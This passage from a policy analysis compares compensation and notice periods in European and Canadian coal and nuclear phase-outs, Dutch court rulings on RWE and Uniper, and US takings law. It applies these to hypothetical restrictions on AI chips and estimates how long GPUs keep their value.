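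LEAG gets this money on top of long notice. Its plants will close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion compensation*. Those dates are 8 to 18 years after the law passed. The final payment may be lower, depending on the profit formula.

RWE had to close its first unit within months, while its newest units could originally run until 2038. In 2022 the company and the government agreed to close those by 2030 instead, but the payment stayed at €2.6 billion. Suppose a unit opened in 2012 with an economic life of 40 years. At the 7.5% discount rate Germany used for RWE, the owner would lose 19% of the unit's 2020 value if it closed in 2038 and 42% if it closed in 2030. A payment based on the length of notice should therefore have risen, but Germany used its revised calculation of lost profits to justify the old sum, according to EU Reporter.

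The German law set up auctions for closing hard coal plants. Owners bid the amount they wanted for closing, and the regulator, the Federal Network Agency, picked the bids that saved the most carbon dioxide per euro. In the first auction, in 2020, it bought out 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, an average of €66,000 per megawatt. The winners had to stop selling coal power a month after the results.

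The maximum bid for closing hard-coal plants fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first auction to €89,000 in the last, and from 2027 the law requires closures without payment. Owners could therefore close early for cash or keep earning and close later without compensation. Notice and cash came closer to being substitutes here than in any of the other exits.

### Nuclear exits in Germany and Belgium

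Germany's 2002 nuclear law capped the electricity each reactor could still produce, based on a total running time of about 32 years. The newest reactor had opened in 1989, so it could run until about 2021. If it would otherwise have lasted 40 years, those 19 years of notice covered 88% of its remaining value at a discount rate of 8%. The oldest reactors had only a few years left. The owners had agreed to these terms in 2000 and received no money.

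In August 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed eight reactors immediately and gave the other nine deadlines between 2015 and 2022. Some owners could no longer produce all the electricity that a 2002 law had allowed them. After long litigation, the state agreed in 2021 to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, including €1.425 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE. Nearly all of it was compensation for this lost electricity, and so for notice that the state had granted and later withdrawn.

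Belgium's 2003 law limited its seven reactors to 40 years of operation. They had opened between 1975 and 1985, so they were due to close between 2015 and 2025, though later governments extended several of them. The owners got 12 to 22 years of notice and no payment. If the reactors' economic life was 40 years, the owners lost nothing. If the reactors could have run profitably for 60 years, as some elsewhere are licensed to do, the notice period covered 67% of the oldest reactors' remaining value and 86% of the newest ones', at an 8% discount rate.

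### The cases side by side

In the table, notice and remaining life both run from the year of the announcement or law, and the modern Dutch plants and the German reactors are assumed to last 40 years.

| Case | Notice | Life left | Payment | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 2019, Hemweg | 3 weeks | confidential | €52.5 million | €81,000 |
| Netherlands 2019, Amer | 5 years | 13 years | none | none |
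| Netherlands 2019, modern plants | 10 years | about 35 years | none | none |
| Netherlands 2021, Onyx offer | 2 months | 8 years until the ban | up to €212.5 million | up to €291,000 |
| Canada 2012, units from before 1986 | up to 17 years | up to 23 years | none | none |
| Alberta 2015, six units | 15 years | 21 to 46 years | C$1.1 billion in 2016 money | C$420,000 (just under €300,000) |
| Britain 2015 | 9 years | short for most plants | none | none |
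| Germany 2020, RWE lignite | 4 months to 18 years, later at most 10 | disputed | €2.6 billion | about €300,000 |
| Germany 2020, LEAG lignite | 8 to 18 years | disputed | up to €1.75 billion | up to about €300,000 |
| Germany 2020, first hard-coal auction | 1 month | varied | €317 million | €66,000 |
| Germany 2020, hard coal from 2027 | 7 years or more | varied | none | none |
| Germany 2002, nuclear | up to 19 years | up to 27 years | none | none |
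| Germany 2011, nuclear | 0 to 11 years | up to 18 years | €2.43 billion | paid per unit of lost electricity |
| Belgium 2003, nuclear | 12 to 22 years | 12 to 22 years under the law | none | none |

Four of the payments come to about €300,000 per megawatt, although notice ranged from two months to 18 years. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since Alberta started from book values and Germany from negotiated sums, but it does show that the length of notice is a poor guide to the payment. Hemweg's owner had almost no notice and got about a quarter as much per megawatt.

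The covered share is no better at predicting which owners got paid. It is about 70% for both a Canadian unit from 1974 and Keephills 3, but only the owners of Keephills 3 got paid. The modern Dutch plants had a lower covered share than either, and their owners got nothing for the ban.

### Why some owners got both

Alberta paid TransAlta even though the company accepts in the agreement that the province has no legal obligation to compensate it. Bankes, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Narwhal that "the province didn't have to pay a cent".

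Alberta wanted private investment in new power plants. Companies there decide for themselves whether to build, and they earn money only from the electricity they sell. Terry Boston, a retired grid operator who advised the government, estimated that replacing coal would take C$20 billion to C$30 billion of new plants. He concluded, based partly on input from 25 investment institutions, that investors would not put up enough money unless the province compensated the owners of the six coal units.

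To keep receiving payments under the agreements, TransAlta must invest a minimum amount in Alberta's electricity business every year, keep its head office in the province and maintain a certain number of jobs. It also gave up the right to sue over the coal exit, and it must return every payment if it burns coal after 2030.

Alberta paid nothing for the coal mines that supplied these plants, even those that Capital Power and TransAlta partly or wholly owned. The American mining company Westmoreland, which owned none of the six units, demanded at least C$470 million through the trade dispute. A mine might lose as much from the exit as a power plant, but the province needed investment in new power plants, not in mines.

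Owners can also bargain by threatening to delay a closure. The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in December 2019 that the country had to cut emissions to 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Hemweg produced about 2% of the country's carbon dioxide, so closing it quickly mattered a lot. The European Commission thought that Vattenfall would probably have gone to court to slow the closure if it had received no money. The Dutch government even paid before the Commission had approved the payment, which EU rules forbid if the money counts as state aid. A government that needs a closure this year has a strong reason to settle, because it can't wait out a lawsuit as it could if the closure were ten years away. Governments that wanted to restrict AI chips within months would have the same reason to settle.

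In Germany, regional politics probably explains much of the gap between lignite and hard coal. Lignite is too heavy and wet to be worth moving far, so its power plants stand next to the mines, and closing a plant affects the mine too. LEAG is one of the largest employers in Lusatia, a poor region on the Polish border. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that part of LEAG's compensation pays for helping employees into new work. The federal government separately promised the coal regions up to €40 billion.

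The two lignite companies also negotiated one at a time. The European Commission treated their payments as two individual measures rather than a general scheme. Hard-coal owners had to bid against each other, and any of them could lose the contract to a cheaper plant.

Hard-coal plants were also in worse financial shape than their age suggests. Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg cost about €3 billion and opened in 2015. In the first auction, Vattenfall gave up the five-year-old plant for at most €165,000 per megawatt, or about €264 million. It evidently thought the 35 years the plant had left on paper were worth less than a tenth of what it had spent.

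This makes the unpaid cases hard to interpret. Most British owners got nothing because their plants had almost no remaining value. The owners of the modern Dutch plants also got nothing for the 2030 ban, but their plants were still valuable, as shown by the high price Riverstone could command for closing just eight years early. Only the Dutch case is evidence that a government can take valuable operating years from an owner with notice but no payment.

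## When courts accept notice in place of payment

RWE and Uniper, which own two of the three modern Dutch coal plants, sued over receiving ten years' notice and no cash. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, according to SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*. A district court in The Hague dismissed the claims in November 2022. On 24 June 2025 the city's court of appeal, the Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), also refused Uniper compensation and rejected RWE's appeal over the older Amer plant.

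The court's reasoning in Uniper's case only partly supports the idea that long notice can legally replace money. The judges gave some weight to the company's ten years' notice, but Uniper lost mainly because they thought it should have foreseen a ban when it decided to build.

### Taking property or regulating its use

Both companies relied on the protection of property in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the legal blog GAVC Law, the district court asked whether the owner had property, whether the state had interfered with it, whether the interference had a basis in law and whether it served the general interest. The state argued that uncertain future earnings are not property, but the court held that a long-term right to use the site was enough to count as property. The remaining question was whether the ban struck a fair balance between the public's interest and the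 owner's.

Whether the state must pay then depends largely on how the court classifies the interference. The state normally has to pay if it takes property. If it only regulates how the owner may use the property, the court doesn't presume that payment is due and weighs the lack of it as just one factor.

A state can also effectively take property while leaving the owner with the title. To decide whether this had happened, the Gerechtshof Den Haag applied a test from a 2016 Dutch Supreme Court ruling on a fur farming ban. Under this test, judges look at the real effect on the business as a whole. Even if the business has to end, there is no taking if the owner keeps some economic interest in its assets or some meaningful use for them.

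Uniper argued that its Maasvlakte plant in the port of Rotterdam would be worthless from 2030, because converting it to biomass or another fuel would be unprofitable. The court was not convinced that the plant would have to close. Even if it did, the court said, the closure would not be a taking, because Uniper has a lease of more than 79 years on well-connected port land, runs a large energy storage system next door and has had plans for hydrogen there. The court also quoted Uniper's sustainability report, in which the company saw a future for its sites but not for coal.

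This is a hard test for an owner to meet, and the owner has the burden of proof.

The minister responsible for the coal law had taken a different view in parliament. He called the notice "compensation in kind" but added that owners needed another way to operate their plants, because otherwise the law would be a closure law and, in a sense, expropriation. Both companies quoted this in court. The judges did not give it decisive weight, because he had said it in a debate and nothing showed that it was based on a legal assessment of the plants.

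### Two plants and four factors

After classifying the ban as regulation, the court mainly weighed how severe the interference was, whether the owner could have foreseen it when investing, the start date the state had chosen, and how effective the ban would be.

| | Amer (RWE) | Maasvlakte (Uniper) |
|---|---|---|
| In service | 1993 | 2014, officially 2016 |
| Investment decision examined | purchase of the plant, autumn 2009 | final decision to build, April 2009 |
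| Coal ban starts | 2025 | 2030 |
| Severity in the worst case | medium at most | very serious |
| Foreseeability | weighed heavily against RWE | weighed heavily against Uniper |
| Start date | favored the state | some weight for the state |
| Payment | none | none |

Amer was the easier case. On appeal, RWE dropped its €62 million figure and asked for the amount to be set in a later procedure. The plant has burned only biomass since the ban began, according to RWE's *Annual Report 2025*. RWE complained that it could not go back to coal when its biomass subsidy ended in 2027. The Gerechtshof Den Haag assumed for the sake of argument that Amer would have to close that year. Even then, the plant would have run for 34 years of its 40-year technical life, and the court attributed such a closure mainly to the loss of the subsidy.

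Maasvlakte cost about €1.6 billion, and the ban takes effect roughly 15 years after it opened. The court again assumed the worst case and said the loss would be very serious if the plant could not be converted. At the Hemweg discount rate of 9.1%, the first 15 of an assumed 40 years account for about 76% of the plant's opening-day value, though the court made no such calculation. It accepted that the damage could be heavy but still required Uniper to bear all of it.

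### What Uniper should have seen in 2009

The Gerechtshof Den Haag reviewed six years of letters, reports and parliamentary answers leading up to the final investment decision. The Dutch government had often spoken in favor of new coal plants, but always on the condition that they fit its climate policy. In 2007 the environment minister said that emissions from coal plants were incompatible with that policy in the long run. She wanted carbon capture, which stores the emissions underground, to become compulsory within ten years, and she told investors to include it in their financial forecasts.

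Uniper's predecessor had accepted this. It wrote to the city of Rotterdam in 2008 that it expected full-scale capture at the new plant to be feasible by 2020. The plant never captured its emissions. The court thought Uniper should have realized in 2009 that the state might turn to another measure with the same effect if capture failed.

The court held that Uniper could have foreseen the risk even without a law in place or any mention of a coal ban. It cited a 2018 European ruling about an Irish mussel company that had bought a new boat when the European Commission was already pursuing Ireland over its protection of nature. The company had to bear its losses from the temporary fishing ban that followed. The lack of an end date on Uniper's permit did not help it. If Uniper had bet that cheap, reliable electricity would take priority over the climate, that was a normal business risk.

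RWE relied on a minister's written statement from 2003 that anyone building a coal plant must be sure that it could still run in fifteen years. The Gerechtshof Den Haag replied that the later warnings had superseded this statement by the time RWE bought Amer in 2009.

The court asked what RWE could foresee when it bought Amer. The plant had been running since 1993, well before any of these warnings, so an owner who had held it from the start would have had a better argument.

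### How much the notice counted

The transition period worked differently for the two plants. Amer's five-year period gave RWE time to finish its switch to biomass, and the Gerechtshof Den Haag counted that in the state's favor. The court's reasoning did not depend on whether RWE earned enough in those years to make up for its loss.

Maasvlakte had no switch to finish. Uniper could profit from its investment without restriction for the ten years, and the plant was still producing electricity in 2025, though less than before, according to Uniper (2026). The Gerechtshof Den Haag gave this only some weight. It noted that 2030 was the latest the ban could start and still meet the country's climate obligations, so Uniper had received the longest notice available. The court thus judged the notice by how long the state could wait, without asking how much time Uniper needed to recover its money.

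The district court had been more willing to accept notice in place of payment. According to GAVC Law, it held that the long transition left enough room for compensation. Insurance Journal (2022) similarly reports that the court ruled as it did because the companies could have expected the ban and had time to adjust.

RWE and Uniper also argued that the ban would do little good, because other power stations would burn more fuel and other companies would use the emission permits that the closures freed up. Neither company claimed that this would cancel all of the benefit. The court allowed the state wide discretion on environmental policy and accepted that a useful contribution was enough. It also said that the state should have studied the effects on the companies beforehand, but that failing to do so creates no duty to pay if the balance turns out to be fair.

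IISD's *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper* predicted that the 2022 ruling would become an important precedent and weaken other demands for compensation. That seems right for owners whose governments warned them. No appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court had come to light by early December 2026, and the court had published no ruling on either plant. The companies had three months to appeal, so the judgments are probably final, although a pending appeal can go unreported for a long time.

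### Shortening a promised notice period

The Dutch government did, however, pay coal plant owners for restricting production during the notice period it had already promised them. In 2022 it temporarily limited each plant to 35% of the carbon dioxide the plant would emit at full capacity, then lifted the limit when Russian gas supplies fell that June. *Evaluatie van de besluitvorming inzake de nadeelcompensatie* (Tjepkema, van Emmerik and van Drunen, 2024) reviews how the government came to pay for those months. The government argued that owners could have foreseen the coal ban but not the limit, because the 2019 law had promised them five or ten years to earn back their investments.

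This was the legislature's reasoning, and no court had ordered the payment. But it is consistent with Germany's payments to nuclear companies for electricity it had promised to let them generate, then disallowed after Fukushima. A government that gives chip owners two years' notice, then cuts it to three months because a new model alarms it, should expect a similar claim. It could reduce that risk by stating in the original announcement what would bring the deadline forward.

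### Notice as payment in American zoning

American cities have used notice in place of payment for much longer, and the length of the notice is often the main issue there. When a city rezones an area for housing, a repair shop already there becomes a "nonconforming use". The city can let it stay indefinitely or give it a fixed number of years to recover its investment and leave. Lawyers call this period *amortization*.

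*City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954) is the classic case for accepting notice in place of payment. Gage ran a plumbing supply business in an area the city had zoned for housing, and a 1946 ordinance gave such businesses five years to stop operating there. Moving would cost about $5,000, while the business had sales of at least $125,000 a year. The California appeal court upheld the deadline, reasoning that banning new businesses and ending existing ones after a reasonable time differ only in degree.

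Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected notice as a substitute for payment in *PA Northwestern Distributors v. Zoning Hearing Board* (1991). An adult bookstore had opened legally in Moon Township, near Pittsburgh, and within weeks the township passed an ordinance that gave it 90 days to comply with new location rules. The majority held that forcing out a lawful use takes property without payment, however long the notice period. The chief justice would have allowed a reasonable period but thought 90 days was too short. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give chip owners 120 days.

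Gage could continue his business elsewhere at little cost, which is probably why his case looks so easy. A company facing consolidation might be in a similar position if it could move its chips to a monitored site and keep most of its customers. A company that depends on large training runs for its income would not have that option.

Texas changed its rules in 2023 with Senate Bill 929. If a city orders a nonconforming use to stop, the owner or tenant can choose between two remedies. One is cash for the fall in the property's market value plus the direct costs of stopping, such as moving or ending a lease. The other is to keep operating until the business has earned that same amount.

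The law covers land use, but its rule would suit chips well. Suppose a restriction would make the $34,200 chip from the earlier calculation worthless. Its owner could take the cash now or run the chip for another 3.4 years, earning $10,000 a year. Those earnings would be worth about $29,900 today, or 87% of the cash. Running the $1.2 billion plant for 12 more years would be worth only 64% of its cash value.

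Most owners would therefore prefer the cash, particularly owners of long-lived assets. But the owner chooses, and could insist on running a chip for almost its entire economic life. A government that wants to stop frontier training within months couldn't accept that. It could adopt the Texas rule for chips that do little harm during the notice period and offer only cash for the rest.

### Which restrictions on AI chips look like taking

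Consolidation would probably count as regulation rather than a taking, because owners would keep their title and their income from inference. Even a company that had to shut down all its chips might not meet the Dutch test for a taking, because it would still have its buildings, its land and a grid connection that other data centers would pay for.

| Measure | What the owner keeps | Likely classification under the Dutch test |
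|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | chips and inference income | regulation |
| Move to a monitored facility | title and remote use | regulation |
| Shutdown after failed verification | title, site, perhaps resale value | regulation for most, disputed for some |
| Compulsory sale to the state | nothing but the price | taking |
| Compulsory destruction | scrap and the site | taking, with exceptions |

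Shutdown is the hardest of these to classify. Some cloud companies, including CoreWeave in the United States, have borrowed money through subsidiaries that own chips and little else. After a shutdown, such a subsidiary could argue that it had lost its whole business. A court would then have to decide whether to assess the loss against the subsidiary's business or the whole group's. The Dutch judges treated what anyone in the RWE and Uniper groups knew in 2009 as known to the subsidiaries, but they did so to decide what was foreseeable. They might be less willing to combine a group's assets.

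Owners should also be careful about what they tell investors. Many defend their spending by saying that older chips will move from training to inference and keep earning. This would hurt them in court if they later argued that a training ban had made the chips worthless, just as Uniper's sustainability report hurt its case.

Courts have long allowed states to destroy dangerous things without paying for them, even though compulsory destruction of a chip looks like taking because it ends every possible use of it. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the destruction of books that British courts had found obscene, and treated it as control of property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court let Virginia cut down healthy cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying for the cedars. A government could argue that unmonitored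 frontier compute is dangerous in the same way. That argument is weakened by the fact that the same chip would be legal in a monitored facility. If monitoring works, the state has a milder way to remove the danger, and a court would want to know why it chose destruction without payment instead.

### Could buyers of 2023 to 2026 have seen it coming?

There is a fairly good case that they could. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That month, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. In November 2023, the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised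 in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits set in advance.

The promises in Seoul resemble the coal companies' promises about carbon capture, because in both cases an industry said it would make its product safe by technical means. If the safeguards don't arrive, a Dutch judge could reason that the companies should have expected the state to act by other means. A parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, quotes the district court as requiring companies to be especially alert to new measures when society is debating whether their activity should be allowed at all.

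The case against starts from what governments told chip buyers. Dutch ministers repeatedly attached a climate condition to their support for coal and spelled out what it might require. American policy on AI moved the other way. An executive order from October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that July his administration published a plan to speed up permits for data centers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties such as risk assessment for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't ban them. A buyer who read all of this carefully would have expected paperwork, and would have found very little that pointed to a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP or to inspectors in the data center.

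The short life of a chip also helps the buyer. Uniper had to consider a plant that might run until the 2050s, a period in which a drastic change in climate policy was likely. A chip buyer only has to consider the next four years or so. The buyer can consistently believe that governments will restrict frontier training one day and that this year's chips will be worn out by then.

The answer probably depends on who bought the chips and when. The Dutch judges expected large professional companies to be very cautious. A frontier laboratory that bought chips in December 2026, days after OpenAI's leaders had called for limits on superintelligence, would have trouble claiming that a limit on training surprised it. A university that bought a small cluster in early 2023 could make that claim much more credibly. Almost nobody could have foreseen being forced to destroy their chips.

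If courts follow the Dutch approach, governments can also weaken the claims of later buyers by issuing a clear official warning. Coal plants last so long that most owners had invested before the warnings became serious. AI chips last only four years, so nearly all those in use at the end of 2030 would have been bought after a warning given today. The warning would weaken claims over used chips even sooner if courts treat their buyers as the Dutch court treated RWE when it bought Amer.

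### Different countries and investment treaties

Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), American courts usually judge a regulation by its economic impact, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. These factors are close to the Dutch ones, but the length of notice is not a separate factor. An owner whose land loses all its value to a new regulation is usually entitled to payment. Chips, however, are movable property, and in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Supreme Court remarked that owners of such property should know that new regulation might make it worthless. The government must still pay for movable goods that it physically takes, as the Court held for raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). An American government could therefore probably restrict training without paying most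 owners, but it would have to pay if it seized the chips.

In China, the other country that would lead the draft agreement, the constitution requires compensation for expropriated private property. But courts there cannot strike down a national law for violating that requirement, so an owner would depend on what the government decides to offer.

Foreign owners may have another option, because many investment treaties let them bring claims against a state to an international tribunal, which applies the treaty instead of national law. RWE did this in February 2021 under the Energy Charter Treaty. It alleged that the Netherlands had not allowed enough time and resources for the move away from coal, according to Ecolex's *RWE v. Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2026). Uniper brought a similar claim.

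Neither tribunal decided whether ten years was enough. Uniper asked to withdraw in December 2022 because of the German government's rescue package for the company, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023), sent to parliament in March. In July 2023 Germany's highest civil court confirmed that, under EU law, the treaty gives no valid basis for arbitration between an EU company and an EU state. That ruling did not automatically end RWE's case because tribunals at the World Bank's arbitration center rule on their own powers, as the ministry pointed out in a later letter. RWE withdrew its claim in October 2023.

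Companies still use investment treaties to challenge regulation. Duurzaamnieuws' *Waarom ExxonMobil de EU aanklaagt, en waarom juristen alarm slaan* (2026) reports that ExxonMobil is using one against a European rule that would make it help build underground storage for carbon dioxide. The Energy Charter Treaty covers energy, so owners of AI chips would mostly have to rely on general investment treaties, and their protection would depend on where the parent company is based. The United States and China have no such treaty, so an American company with a data center in China would have to challenge a restriction under Chinese law, while a competitor from a country that has a treaty with China might be able to take the same restriction to a tribunal.

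## Estimating how long AI chips keep their value

The top-up payment for a chip depends mostly on how many more years the chip will earn money, and estimates range from three to nine years. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a chip's accounting, physical and economic lives. The rest is about the rental market, where rents for old chips rose in late 2025, which surprised most observers.

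Most of the evidence concerns four Nvidia chips. From oldest to newest, they are the V100, the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the B200, from the Blackwell generation.

### The accounts and the hardware

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that large cloud companies now write off their servers over five or six years, up from three or four. But in early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. Around the same time, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

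Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks these lives are too long and estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because an accounting life is the time a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before spreading the cost over those three years.

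This makes the accounting life a poor basis for compensation, because two owners with the same loss could receive different amounts. Suppose a government copied Alberta's coal rule and paid the book value multiplied by the share of the remaining life that falls after the deadline. With two years' notice, the owner of a two-year-old chip that cost $40,000 would receive $13,300 if the accounts used a six-year life, but only $8,000 if they used a five-year life. These figures leave out Alberta's discounting and its deduction for reusable parts.

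The hardware lasts longer than any of these accounting lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch. Microsoft's Azure had retired the newer V100 at eight years, and both clouds dropped the K80, which is older than either, at about seven. The chips still worked in every case. However, these ages are measured from each model's launch, so a card bought two years after launch served two years less.

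Few cards break. Technicians at Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois, replaced six cards in total, which works out to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The H100 rate is rough because it is based on about two cards over five months, but at that rate 95% of H100s would still work after six years. A much higher figure of 9% a year comes from Meta's count of interruptions while training Llama 3, but a restart fixes most of the memory errors behind such interruptions.

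### Rents fell and then rose

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis gets these prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. The next table uses the longer price history published with the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

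| H100 rent per hour | Market-wide index | One-year contracts, middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not given | $2.10–2.70 |

By early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, most analysts had expected H100 rents to keep falling as the faster Blackwell chips arrived, but demand from AI coding agents and image and video generation used up the spare capacity. Memory prices also jumped, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them.

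Reported short-term rents since then vary by source. Zeoli gives $2.75 for 14 September 2026. A week earlier, the trading platform Ornn had reported $3.28, up 22% in a month (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A government valuing chips should use what customers paid, since the advertised price was 29% higher.

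The most recent news is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the weeks before its late-November publication. But 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that B200 rents rose between May and November by 28% for immediate use, 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. Rents for the H100 and A100 rose less. The smaller increase for longer contracts suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease.

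These swings in rent change profit by a larger percentage, because running costs stay about the same. Zeoli puts the cash cost of an H100 at $0.40 an hour. After that cost, a chip that is busy 70% of the time earns about $8,000 a year at a rent of $1.70 an hour and $12,000 at $2.35, so the 38% rise in rent raised profit by half. A government that valued chips in October 2025 would have paid owners far less than one that valued them five months later.

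Short-term rents can also overstate what a chip will earn. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that a gigawatt of AI data centers brings in $40 billion a year. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), that matches the price of contracts lasting three to six months, but contracts of five years or more pay a quarter to just under half as much. For a chip already under a long contract, the valuation should use the contract price until the contract ends.

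### What used chips sell for

Resale prices look much worse for owners. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a working cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, collected prices from eBay. A V100 that cost $10,000 new sold for about $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. The 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen 84.2%, from $12,000 to $1,900.

They fitted the prices with this curve, where P₀ is the launch price, t is the age in months, and τ and β describe the timing and shape of the fall:

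price = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

If β is 1, the price falls by the same percentage every month, and if it is above 1, the price falls by a larger percentage each month as the chip ages. Cao and colleagues found a β of 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. Their curve puts the A100's price at about 73% of its launch price after four years, 42% after five and 13% after six. The data start three or four years after launch, so the curve provides little information about the early years.

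It is hard to see why anyone would sell a six-year-old A100 for $1,900 when renting it out earns more than that in a year. According to Zeoli, a chip of that age rents for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. At 70% use, that is a profit of $3,800 to $7,200 a year.

One probable reason is that the eBay price is for a bare card, which earns nothing without a server, a network connection, cooling and customers. The price also depends on the model. Cao and colleagues use $5,800 for a used A100 elsewhere in their paper, probably for the version with more memory. Even so, the second-hand price looks like a poor guide to what an installed chip is worth to its owner.

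New chips have lately risen in value. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) reports, again from Silicon Data, that B200s were selling for 158% of their original price. It also quotes Huang as saying that a chip lasts at least eight years, though he has an interest in buyers believing this.

### The argument for three years

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports his figures for the H100, which show a profit of $36,000 (a 137% return) in its second year but a loss of more than $4,400 (a −34% return) in its fourth.

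Brightman calls a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of the purchase price. This test is sensible for deciding whether to buy a chip but wrong for setting compensation, because an owner who has already paid for the chip will keep running it as long as revenue exceeds running costs.

The difference could change the answer for the fourth year. The two returns imply that the capital invested in the chip shrinks by about $6,700 a year, which matches writing off $40,000 over six years. If Brightman subtracted that amount to get his $4,400 loss, the chip still brought in about $2,300 more than its other costs that year. His results worsened quickly after that, so his figures might support a life of four or five years under the definition that matters here. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, puts the useful life at five to six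 years.

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, however, Mihir Kshirsagar doubts that enough customers exist for all the chips that frontier laboratories will discard. He also points out that data centers are short of electricity. If a new chip does several times as much work per watt, an operator may unplug an old one to free up power, even if the old chip still covers its costs.

Kshirsagar thought that H100 rents of about $2.10 an hour in December 2025 were already close to running costs. That looks mistaken, because Zeoli puts running costs at $0.40 an hour. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), gives a similar estimate of about $200,000 a year for a rack of 72 newer chips, or $0.32 per chip-hour. Rents also rose after December, although Kshirsagar's argument implied that they should fall.

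His point about electricity is better, but in 2026 it didn't yet justify scrapping H100s. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000. At the hourly rents Ornn reported in September, $3.28 and $6.75, a kilowatt of H100s brought in $4.70 an hour and a kilowatt of B200s $6.75. At 70% use, switching would bring in another $12,600 a year per kilowatt, but a B200 costs about $75,000 with its share of the system, so the replacement would take six years to pay for itself. A much more efficient generation or cheaper new servers could change that.

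Carpinelli and colleagues think worries about chips' short lives may be overstated, because new data centers earn back their cost in about a year and can later move old chips to easier work. Their payback calculation uses the prices cloud companies quote and assumes the data center is full. At the five-year contract prices Cape Fear Advisors found, earning back Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt would take roughly three to five years, not counting running costs.

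### The profit from one H100

Zeoli calculates the earnings of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. The chip is rented out 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, at prevailing short-term rates. After cash costs, it earns $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. For years four to six, he assumes the contract price of $2.35 an hour, at which the chip earns about $12,000 a year. The six-year total is $101,000, half of it earned in the first two years.

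Suppose a government announces a restriction when this chip is two years old. Only the remaining four years of earnings matter, and they total $50,700 before discounting. One year of notice covers $14,700 of that, or 29%, and two years cover $26,700, or 53%. With a discount rate of 8%, the shares are 32% and 57%.

Those undiscounted shares are close to those in the earlier example of a chip with four years left and level profit. The chip's profit does fall steeply, but mostly in its first two years.

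The next table changes Zeoli's assumptions for the same two-year-old chip, without discounting.

| Assumption | Remaining value | Covered by 1 year | Covered by 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops earning after 3 years | $14,700 | 100% | 100% |
| Stops earning after 5 years | $38,700 | 38% | 69% |
| Stops earning after 6 years (Zeoli) | $50,700 | 29% | 53% |
| 6 years, rent falls 18% a year after year 4 | $43,300 | 34% | 62% |
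| 6 years, owner rents on one-year contracts | $44,300 | 19% | 46% |

The table includes a fourth row because Zeoli's assumption that rent stays level in the last three years may be optimistic. The A100's rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020.

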